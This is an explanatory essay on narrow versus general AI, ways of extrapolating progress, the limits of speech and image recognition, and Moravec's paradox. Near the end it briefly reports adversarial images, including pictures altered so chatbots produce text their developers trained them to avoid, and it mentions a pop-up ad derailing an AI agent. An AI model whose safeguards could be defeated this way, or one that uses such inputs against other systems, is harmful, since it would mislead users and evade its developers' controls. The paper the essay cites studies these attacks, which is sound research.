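# Narrow AI, general intelligence and the limits of extrapolating AI trends

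## Narrow AI, general intelligence and three meanings of "linear"

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to rely on two inferences. The first is that if a system does well at some task, machines must be closer to human-level intelligence. The second is that if scores have risen at some rate, they will keep rising at that rate, so extending the trend gives the date of the next milestone. Both inferences have a mixed record. Self-driving cars took years longer than forecast, while AI systems that write and converse arrived sooner than many forecasts predicted.

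Narrow AI means a system for one kind of task. For example, a phone's dictation feature turns speech into text, but more dictation won't enable it to plan a holiday. General intelligence is the ability to learn and do a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, as people can. A new hotel receptionist can learn the booking software in a week, calm a guest whose room has flooded, and work out what to do when the card machine fails, even though nobody prepared her for that.

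A machine with that sort of breadth would be artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People disagree about how much breadth it needs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by AI systems and checked by human researchers, lists eight definitions. One requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work, and another requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution.

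Nearly all the systems in this debate, narrow or broad, are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units. Each layer passes numbers to the next. Training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights, without anyone writing the rules by hand. The network makes a prediction about an example, then an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous number of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network for images, whose first layers may learn to detect edges while deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects.

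A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools such as a web browser. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. For example, a benchmark might contain a few hundred maths problems and score each model by the share it gets right.

### Why the old division fits badly

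Ten years ago it was easy to find clear examples of narrow AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) gave the example of software that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who gave that label could also tell you what shape a Frisbee is, whether you can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The software could answer none of these questions, because it could only label photographs. Brooks complained that people see a machine perform a task and assume it has the competence a human would need to perform it equally well.

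The complaint may still hold, but the example no longer supports it. A single language model that accepts images can now label that photograph, answer the questions about Frisbees, write a program to sort the rest of the album and explain the program aloud, so "narrow" is the wrong word for it.

The hotel-desk sense of "general" doesn't fit well either. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, call the abilities of such systems "jagged". Models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they also miscounted objects in pictures, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Gaps like these can close from one model to the next,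 and some of the examples are probably out of date. But they show that a system can cover a huge range of tasks and still be unreliable at some easy ones within that range.

The terms are also hard to apply to specialized systems. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as "general-purpose AI" because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. That's reasonable for their purposes, but most people would call AlphaFold 3 narrow, since it can't do things like write an email.

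### Three claims under one word

"Linear" sounds like a precise term. In arguments about AI it covers at least three claims:

- Equal steps: progress adds the same amount in each period.
- Constant factor: progress multiplies by the same amount in each period, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.
- Single path: progress runs along one road from narrow skills to general intelligence, so that any improvement anywhere is movement towards the end of the road.

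Only growth in equal steps is linear in the strict sense. Constant-factor growth is exponential, but people call it linear because it looks like a straight line on charts with a logarithmic vertical axis. The single-path claim is about where progress leads, not how fast it goes.

Suppose a score is 10 in the first year and 20 in the second. Growth by equal steps would take it to 30 in the third year, while growth by a constant factor would take it to 40. Both patterns fit the first two scores perfectly, as does an S-curve (also called a logistic or sigmoid curve), in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling.

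| Year | Equal steps | Doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 36 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 56 |
| 5 | 50 | 160 | 74 |
| 6 | 60 | 320 | 86 |

After t years the equal-steps score is 10 + 10t and the doubling score is 10 × 2^t. The logarithm of the doubling score is log 10 + t × log 2, a straight line with slope log 2. On a logarithmic scale, 10, 20, 40 and 80 are therefore evenly spaced and the doubling series looks straight, while the equal-steps series flattens. In the S-curve column, the ratio of the ground covered to the ground remaining grows by a factor of 2.25 each year, starting at 10/90 in the first year and reaching 20/80 in the second.

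The ranking of the columns also depends on how far ahead one looks. The S-curve stays above equal steps for several years but has fallen permanently below them by year ten. So a forecaster who expects a plateau may expect more progress over the next few years than one who draws a straight line.

When Brooks ran a large laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he used a real series of this kind to impress sponsors. He showed them how much music storage about $400 would buy in an iPod: 10 gigabytes in 2003, then 20, 40, 80, and 160 in 2007. (The shorter version of his essay, MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, starts the series in 2002 and skips 2005, so the storage may not have doubled every year.) Ten more doublings would have meant about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because a person's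 whole music collection fitted in 160 gigabytes and customers stopped paying for more, not because of any physical limit.

The same record of progress can be linear or exponential, depending on the unit. If a machine handles tasks of 10, 20, 40 and then 80 minutes, its progress is exponential when measured in minutes but linear when measured in doublings (0, 1, 2, 3). Unlike storage or chip speed, intelligence has no obvious unit, so "AI progress is linear" means little until the speaker names the quantity.

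### Who is attacking what

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) criticized the assumption that progress comes in equal steps, which he called the "intuitive linear view". A short enough stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, and people mostly remember the short stretch they have just lived through, so even sophisticated commentators project the current pace forward ten or a hundred years. Kurzweil held that the pace doubles about every decade, so a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take 25 years. That figure is correct if each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end, which gives 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and another 40 in the next five years. If the pace rises smoothly, it takes about 30 years.

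"A year of progress" is a vague unit, and for technology in general Kurzweil had little to measure it with except the spacing of what he called paradigm shifts. For computing he had data on the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic chart the data curved upwards instead of following a straight line, because the doubling time (how long a quantity takes to double) fell from three years to two and then to one. So Kurzweil rejected the constant-factor claim as well, for being too slow. He also knew that any single technology eventually stops improving, so his long exponential is a series of S-curves, one for each technology. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and some other approach to take over from them, as they had taken over from vacuum tubes.

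Brooks approaches the constant-factor claim from the opposite side. He calls the habit of expecting exponential progress "exponentialism" and gives three ways an exponential can fail: it reaches a physical limit, demand for further growth ends (as with the iPod), or it was never an exponential. He puts AI in the third category. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, took thirty years to succeed, and nobody predicted that it would. In his view, its success was an isolated event, with no underlying process to guarantee another.

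Later evidence counts against that part of the essay. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software task that AI agents can complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years, which is too sustained a trend to call an "isolated event". His general warning still holds, because even a regular trend can end the way the iPod's did.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) mainly disputes the idea of a single path from narrow to general intelligence, rather than the shape of any curve. The first of the four fallacies she identifies is the belief that the two kinds of intelligence lie on a continuum. She connects it to what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the habit of treating every improvement in a program as an advance towards the final goal. If she is right, scores on narrow tasks could double every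 year for decades without indicating when AGI will arrive.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a split between two groups of specialists. In its account, most researchers around the AGI conferences, held since 2006, have supposed that general intelligence differs in kind from narrow intelligence. People who came to the subject after the recent successes of neural networks tend to expect that improving those networks step by step will produce general intelligence.

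People who expect very fast progress now also complain about linear thinking. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes "exponential blindness" to those who keep underestimating AI. Its example is a preprint on the time-horizon trend, the measure of task length just mentioned, which the research organisation METR tracks. In the preprint, University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that the apparent exponential was an S-curve about to flatten. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that, according to the post, kept to the exponential and so debunked the preprint. New points above a predicted plateau are good evidence against that plateau, but they can't rule out a later one, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential.

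Kurzweil and the 2026 post reject linear thinking and conclude that AI will advance further and sooner than most people expect, while Brooks and Mitchell reject it too but conclude that AGI is further off than enthusiasts expect. The claim that AI progress "isn't linear" is therefore, by itself, consistent with either view.

### From a test score to a forecast about society

Most forecasts combine several of these claims, often within a sentence or two. A typical forecaster might write, "A model has doubled its score on a programming benchmark in a year, so AI can program. At this rate it will outdo every human programmer within three years. Software firms will then hand it their work, and mass unemployment will follow." This argument moves from a task result to general ability, then to a trend, real-world performance and an effect on society.

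Mitchell objects to inferring a general ability from a task result, and the names of benchmarks make that inference easy to miss. By 2021 machines had passed the measured human score on tests named after question answering, reading comprehension and language understanding, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. According to Mitchell, the tests covered very limited versions of those skills, and many let a machine score well through statistical shortcuts.

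To project a trend in an ability, a forecaster has to choose a curve, and the columns of the table above show how much the forecast depends on that choice. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, continued progress at the present rate and a sharp acceleration all plausible between now and 2030, and find little expert consensus about which is most likely.

An accurate forecast of test scores may still overestimate how well AI systems will work in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in controlled tests than in real conditions, partly because the tests leave out much of the messiness of real tasks.

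Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is time for adoption, but some is probably due to wording, since different framings of a single question moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks allows ten to twenty years just for a new research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration,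 and he blames many bad predictions on people who jump from one time scale to another.

AI can have serious effects before the sequence is complete. Sarma and colleagues note that a system falling short of general intelligence on every definition could still pose significant risks in areas such as cybersecurity, and that a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it.

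## What speech and image recognition do, and where they stop

Speech recognition turns a recording into text, and image recognition turns a picture into a label such as "dog" or "bus". In the 2010s both were standard examples of narrow AI, and researchers in both fields announced that machines had matched human performance. They based this on real measurements, but the tests covered much less than human hearing or sight.

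### From sound to text

A microphone records speech as thousands of numbers per second, which trace how the air pressure rises and falls. These numbers are hard to work with because the same word produces different ones every time someone says it. Software therefore cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures how much energy each one has at different pitches. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used windows of 25 milliseconds, starting every 10 milliseconds, with 40 measurements in each. Ten seconds of speech then becomes a grid about 1,000 columns wide and 40 rows high. This grid, called a spectrogram, looks like a picture in which a vowel appears as a stack of horizontal bands and an "s" as a smear near the top.

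A neural network then estimates which speech sounds each part of the spectrogram contains. The same sounds can often fit more than one phrase, such as "ice cream" and "I scream". The system that Xiong and colleagues built at Microsoft produced up to 500 candidate transcripts and used language models to pick the most likely sequence of words. A good part of its accuracy came from predicting what people tend to say. With one of the team's networks, switching from an older word-counting model to neural language models cut the error rate on a standard test from 8.6% to 6.6%.

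Many newer systems do the whole job in a single network, in which an encoder turns the spectrogram into features and a decoder turns the features into text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems. In the most accurate ones, the decoder writes the text piece by piece, basing each piece on what it has already written, much as a language model does. Other designs are faster but less accurate. One processes 6,400 seconds of audio per second, against 525 for the most accurate system, but makes about two-thirds more errors.

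### Counting the errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a nurse says "do not give her the blue tablets after dinner" and the software writes "do give her the new blue tablet after dinner". It has deleted "not", inserted "new" and substituted "tablet" for "tablets", which is three errors in nine words, or an error rate of 33%. If the software had only dropped "not", the rate would have been 11%, because the formula gives every word the same weight, but the next nurse would still have read the opposite of what was said.

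The rate can also go above 100%, because insertions count as errors, and it has no value for a silent recording, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, point out that testers have to decide what to do with "um", repeated words and half-finished words before counting errors. They give five defensible ways to tidy up the same sentence, and the choice can change the result.

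### "Human parity" on the telephone

Microsoft's claim of "human parity" in October 2016 concerned Switchboard, a collection of phone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. According to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017), error rates on Switchboard were stuck at around 15% in the mid-2000s before neural networks reduced them to well below 10%.

Xiong and colleagues measured how well people do by adding the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm. One transcriber typed out each recording and another corrected it, and neither knew it was a test. Their error rate was 5.9% of words, and the machine's was 5.8%. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, the people's error rate was 11.3% and the machine's was 11.0%. Until then, researchers had widely cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues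 could trace that number only to a "personal communication".

IBM's researchers rejected the parity claim a few months later, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They asked expert transcribers for high-quality work and gave them more rounds of listening and access to the rest of the conversation. Those experts made fewer errors. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), from the Microsoft team, gives IBM's human error rates as 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, and calls the human error rate a "moving target".

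Microsoft cut its Switchboard error rate to 5.1% that August. But on the calls between friends and relatives, the 2016 system had made about 60% more errors than IBM's careful listeners. I think the machine matched professionals working at normal speed on two sets of American phone calls, a remarkable result but a much smaller one than "human parity" suggests.

The machine made mostly the same kinds of mistakes as people did, except that it often wrote "uh-huh" when the speaker had said "uh". "Uh-huh" invites the other person to go on, while "uh" signals that the speaker hasn't finished. Xiong and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labelling in the training data caused this error, so it may not reflect a failure to follow the conversation. It added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

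### Other voices

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong counts as unusable, 23% of transcripts were unusable for the Black speakers, against 1.6% for the white speakers.

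The researchers looked for the cause of the gap and ruled out missing words, because the services' vocabularies covered 98–99% of the words that either group used. They had no access to the companies' language models, but the Black speakers' word sequences were, if anything, easier for three public models to predict. The gap was also just as large when both groups said identical phrases. That leaves the part of the system that maps sound to speech, most likely because its training recordings included too few speakers of African American Vernacular English. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used fewer features of that dialect, the error rates were close to those for white Californians.

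This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. A low error rate on Switchboard applies to calls like those in Switchboard. The gap seems to persist, since *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, still treats it as an open problem, though the review relies partly on older measurements.

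### Sentences nobody said

OpenAI released the speech model Whisper in September 2022 and promoted it as having near "human level robustness and accuracy", as Schellmann (2024) reported with the Associated Press. Its transcripts were often excellent, but Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that it sometimes added sentences nobody had said.

"Careless Whisper" examined transcripts that OpenAI's Whisper system produced from 13,140 short interview clips, some with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and some with a control group. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. In one clip the speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, and the transcript added instructions for softened butter in a mixing bowl. A second run of the same clip gave a different recipe, with egg wash. The transcript of a clip about Cinderella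 ended with "Thank you for watching!", which the researchers connect to OpenAI's use of YouTube videos. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they added violence, a false name or a medical condition.

The word error rate barely reflects this kind of failure. If the software transcribes 100 clips of ten words each and adds an invented ten-word sentence to one of them, the overall rate rises by one percentage point. Misspelling ten words scattered across the set would raise it by the same amount, but the invented sentence leaves one speaker with a statement in her transcript that she never made.

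Koenecke and colleagues hypothesise that a decoder working like a language model tends to produce likely text even when the audio contains little information, and their data give this some support. Silence made up slightly more of the clips with invented text than of other clips (29% of the duration against 26%). Invented text appeared in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, who pause more, and in 1.2% of clips from the control group.

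By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still failed on only 12 of the 187 clips it had reliably gotten wrong before. The team found no similar invented text in transcripts from five other companies' services and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favored the competitors, because the team had chosen clips that Whisper got wrong.

Later tests suggest that the problem extends beyond Whisper. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer systems from other developers wrote text for 25–29% of recordings that contained only noise. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, on a test set its researchers had compiled. Whisper's errors also spread to other speech models that developers have trained on its transcripts, a practice noted in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). That paper reports that Whisper still writes sentences over silence and music.

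How often this happens depends heavily on the recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of clips without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on a different set, which fell to 27.3% when the researchers adjusted the network's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. A hospital can't use these figures to estimate how often a normal appointment will produce an invented sentence, because patients and doctors talk for most of an appointment.

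### Speech recognition in 2026

Srivastav and colleagues keep their leaderboard up to date, and these were its word error rates in March 2026:

| Recordings | Best system | Whisper large-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short English clips | 5.42% (Cohere Labs Transcribe) | 7.44% |
| Long English recordings | 7.32% (ElevenLabs Scribe v2) | 11.2% |
| German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese | 2.67% (ElevenLabs Scribe v2) | 4.81% |

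The German and French recordings are of people reading aloud, while the English ones include meetings and company earnings calls. The last row therefore doesn't show that German or French is easier for machines than English.

The same caution applies to comparisons over time. Microsoft's 5.1% error rate in 2017 came from a combination of many networks tuned for one kind of phone call. The leaderboard's best English average in 2026, 5.42%, came from a single model tested on parliamentary speeches, audiobooks, podcasts and other material. A chart with only the two figures would hide these differences and show nine years without progress.

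At least some systems have become more robust to accents. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026) compared speech recognition models on German medical interviews. Two of the best models handled difficult accents and specialist terms well, while Whisper large-v3 made clearly more errors on strong accents. The evidence on speech disorders is older. Using transcripts collected in October 2023, Mei and colleagues found error rates 6–10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia in all six services they tested.

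### Why early assistants seemed so limited

Early versions of Siri and Alexa used speech recognition to produce a transcript. They then matched the transcript to one of a fixed list of intents (actions that developers had programmed) and filled in that intent's slots (the details the action needs). "Play some jazz in the kitchen" would match the intent "play music", with "jazz" in the slot for genre and "kitchen" in the slot for the room. Developers supplied sample phrases for each intent, a classifier chose the closest match, and ordinary code carried out the action.

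Now suppose the developers add an intent for setting timers. The assistant can time the pasta, but nothing in it connects timers with pasta or music. If someone asks "will the pasta be ready before this song ends?", the assistant has both numbers but can't answer, because nobody wrote an intent for comparing them. Somebody could write one, but each new intent adds one ability and leaves the others unchanged, and a list of 100 actions has 4,950 possible pairs.

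Better speech recognition couldn't fix this, because a perfect transcript of the pasta question still matches nothing on the list. In 2017, a chart of falling word error rates might have helped predict when dictation would be good enough for everyday use, but nobody could have used it to predict when an assistant would be able to answer that question.

In newer designs, a language model receives the request, the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools, such as the timer and the music player. It then writes which tools to use, in what order and with what details. Developers still have to build the tools, but they no longer have to foresee every phrasing and combination.

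Apple presented a smarter Siri in June 2024 but had to postpone it because the underlying architecture wasn't good enough, according to MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026). In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would underpin the next version, and Apple showed the result, Siri AI, that June. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* describes an assistant that can find a door code in an old text message, answer questions about what is on the screen and carry out several tasks from one request.

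The early reviews were mostly good. News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026) reports that the first test version still misheard some non-American accents and wouldn't answer questions about the user's physical activity, even though it had access to the Health app. Christoffel was happy with it after a month (*iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, 2026). These are impressions of unfinished software, and nobody seems to have published an error rate for it.

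Amazon's equivalent is Alexa+. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* reports that the old Alexa mainly handled single commands, and that Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026. A month later, an Amazon director spoke of "tens of millions" of users. By late October, Amazon (2026) claimed that "hundreds of millions" of customers used "the new Alexa experiences" and talked to Alexa two to three times more.

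That jump may partly reflect a change in what Amazon counts. In May it gave the Alexa name to Rufus, its shopping chatbot. The chatbot had more than 400 million users over twelve months, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026). These are Amazon's own usage figures, and they don't show how often Alexa+ does what people ask.

### From pixels to a label

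A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A small one of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An image network passes small learned filters over the grid. Each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine the responses into larger patterns.

The last layer scores every label on a fixed list, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. For scores z₁ to zₙ, the share of label i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(z₁) to e^(zₙ). If the only labels are "dog", "cat" and "bus", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. The shares add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, so even for a photograph of a teapot, this network will divide the total between dog, cat and bus. This is a bit like Whisper producing sentences for silent audio, because both systems have to give some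 answer and the right one isn't among those they usually give.

The best-known test of such networks was the ImageNet challenge, which had 1,000 labels and about 1.2 million training photographs. A system could name five labels per picture and was scored as right if the correct one was among them. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep neural network that was wrong on 15.3% of the pictures, while the runner-up was wrong on 26.2%. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was 3.57%, and people often compared that with a human error rate of 5.1%.

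That human figure came mainly from one man. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) reports that he practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person with less practice labelled 258 and got 12% wrong. The list of labels includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and people often failed because they couldn't tell two breeds apart or had forgotten that a label existed. Networks are very good at retaining 1,000 labels, so the comparison favoured them.

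### New photographs of the same things

Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original recipe as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that did best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones too. People who use benchmarks to track progress can fairly point out that the original test generally ranked the networks correctly, even though it overstated their accuracy.

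For ObjectNet, a harsher test, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph ordinary objects in their homes from odd angles, against odd backgrounds and in odd positions, such as a chair lying on its side. Image recognition accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points.

One reason is shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on its training pictures but fails elsewhere. If nearly all the cows in those pictures stand on grass, then grass is good evidence for "cow", and the network may miss a cow on a beach. This isn't a malfunction, since training rewarded the network for correct labels and the grass helped it get them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) collects many such cases.

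Image recognition can also fail on adversarial images, which are photographs changed so slightly that people can't see the difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that a network labelled altered photographs of a school bus and various other things "ostrich". Training adjusts a network's weights, but the attacker leaves these fixed and adjusts the pixels to make a wrong label more likely. Each change is tiny, but tens of thousands of them add up because they all favour that label. Such images are extremely unlikely to arise by accident, so we can learn little from them about everyday accuracy. They do show that a network can reach the same labels as people by using quite different features.

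### What has improved since

The ObjectNet problem has shrunk a lot. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers presented CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures paired with their accompanying text rather than with labels from a fixed list. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet the older network scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%. Their ImageNet scores alone were therefore a poor guide to how well each would handle different pictures.

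Models that handle both text and images have since dropped the fixed list, but some of their remaining weaknesses are basic. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, such as by adding a fourth stripe to a three-stripe sports logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. The models were right only about 17% of the time and tended to give the usual number. This resembles the old problem with cows and grass, except that the misleading evidence now comes from what the model has learned about the world rather than from the background.

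*BabyVision* (2026) tests visual skills that young children have, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting which shape differs. The best model tested, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got about half the items right, compared with about 94% for adults. Several generations of models have come out since, so I expect the gap is smaller now.

Adversarial images still work against newer model designs. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) altered pictures in ways that made chatbots produce text their developers had trained them to avoid.

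### What recognition leaves out

A speech recognizer can get every word right when a nurse says to give a patient her dinner but no tablets, yet it has no goal that the instruction could help or hinder. It won't plan the evening round to follow the instruction, or check whether somebody has confused two patients. If the nurse corrects the spelling of a drug's name today, the recognizer will misspell it again tomorrow unless someone retrains it or adds the name to a list, because its weights don't change while it is in use. It can write "tablets", but it has no information about what tablets are for beyond which words tend to appear near that one.

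Image recognition has the same gaps, as Brooks's Frisbee example showed. After a system labels a scan, a radiologist still has to decide what to do next, and a self-driving car that has correctly labelled a pedestrian still has to predict whether she is about to cross.

Systems built around language models fill some of these gaps. They can explain what tablets are for and plan a series of steps, as the new Siri does when it handles several tasks in one request. But they still mostly don't learn during use. When Siri AI finds a door code in an old message, it looks up the code without changing its weights.

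## Does success at one task lead towards general intelligence?

Dictation software's word error rate fell for decades, but this brought the software no closer to being able to plan a nurse's evening round. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought much of the history of AI followed a similar pattern, in which researchers got a program to do something impressive in a small area, announced a first step towards machine intelligence, and then got stuck.

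### The monkey and the moon

This is the first-step fallacy, a term Dreyfus took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. As Mitchell reports, Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

A monkey climbing a tree does get slightly closer to the moon, but its method stops working at the top of the tree. Anyone who calls the climb a first step is assuming that climbing can reach the moon, which is what is in doubt. Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle in AI was always common sense, the everyday knowledge that, for example, a three-month-old can't play Frisbee.

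This argument shows that an early success is weak evidence, but some unimpressive first steps do lead a long way. In 1926 Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres, lower than many monkeys climb, and rockets built on the same principle later took people to the moon. A bigger rocket can go higher by the same means, but even the best climber can go no higher than the top of the tree. So to judge a first step, we need to know how far the method can be extended, and we can learn very little about that from the height reached so far.

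Mitchell lists three AI systems that people hailed as first steps towards general intelligence: Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997; Watson, IBM's question-answering system; and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. She treats all three as cases of her first fallacy, the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. With hindsight, Deep Blue doesn't look like a step towards general intelligence, but GPT-3 looks more like one.

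### Performance and competence

Brooks explains that the fallacy is tempting because we can usually estimate a person's competence over a much wider area from their performance at one task. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you sensible directions, you'll probably trust her to explain how to pay on the bus too. If a shop assistant sends you to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, you'll ask somebody else where to find the bathroom taps.

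One skill can be evidence of others in a person because a person's skills tend to have a common source. A stranger who knows the way to the station from living in the city has learned about the buses the same way. An image labeller has learned only from labelled photographs, so a good label is no reason to expect any other skill.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to chess. Dozens of programs that run on a laptop outrank every human player, but they can't explain a move except by pointing to the positions it leads to, and can teach people only by playing against them. Making such programs stronger, he wrote, "gets us no closer to competence in chess". Two years later he added that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, while Deep Blue and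 AlphaGo (the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016) could not. Each new problem also needed its own data, code and "custom learning structure".

The third of Mitchell's four fallacies concerns the words researchers use. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", such as calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince himself that it understood anything. Mitchell makes the same complaint about "learning". People who have learned something can usually apply it in a new setting, but getting machines to do this is hard enough that a whole subfield, transfer learning, is devoted to it.

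The fourth fallacy she describes is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that human concepts depend on the body, and doubts that software could have such concepts if it only takes in data and never acts on the world. In a 2021 reply to her paper, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo disagreed with this part most. He pointed out that CLIP already combined pictures with text, and that agents trained by trial and error both perceive and act.

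This seems the weakest of the four, because machine thought may not depend on having a body even if human thought does. A body might still help a machine learn, since pushing a block and seeing it fall teaches cause and effect more directly than watching videos of blocks.

### Moravec's paradox

The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, since our senses and movement have been evolving for about a billion years and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. We see and walk so well that we don't notice how difficult these tasks are.

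If Moravec was right, we can't rank tasks for machines by how hard they are for humans. A child who plays chess at grandmaster level can almost certainly pick up a pawn, but a chess program can't, and building a robot to do it may be harder than writing the program.

Erdil (2024) gives a more careful version of this argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The human genome holds roughly 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes to record, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have encoded our skills directly in the brain, but it could improve the brain's design and the way it learns. Most of that improvement should have gone into skills that are both ancient and vital for survival, such as seeing and moving.

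Erdil thinks the paradox surprises us because we judge how hard a task is by how much people differ at it. Walking seems easy because almost everyone can do it, while maths seems hard because a few people are vastly better at it than the rest. He predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of maths and research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

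Narayanan (2026) objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers tend to ignore both groups because they find them uninteresting. Among the remaining tasks, those that people find hard will naturally look easy for machines, and vice versa.

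He also points out that vision was a standard example of a skill machines couldn't master until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. Narayanan considers the difference between closed domains, such as chess, and open ones, such as law, more important. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

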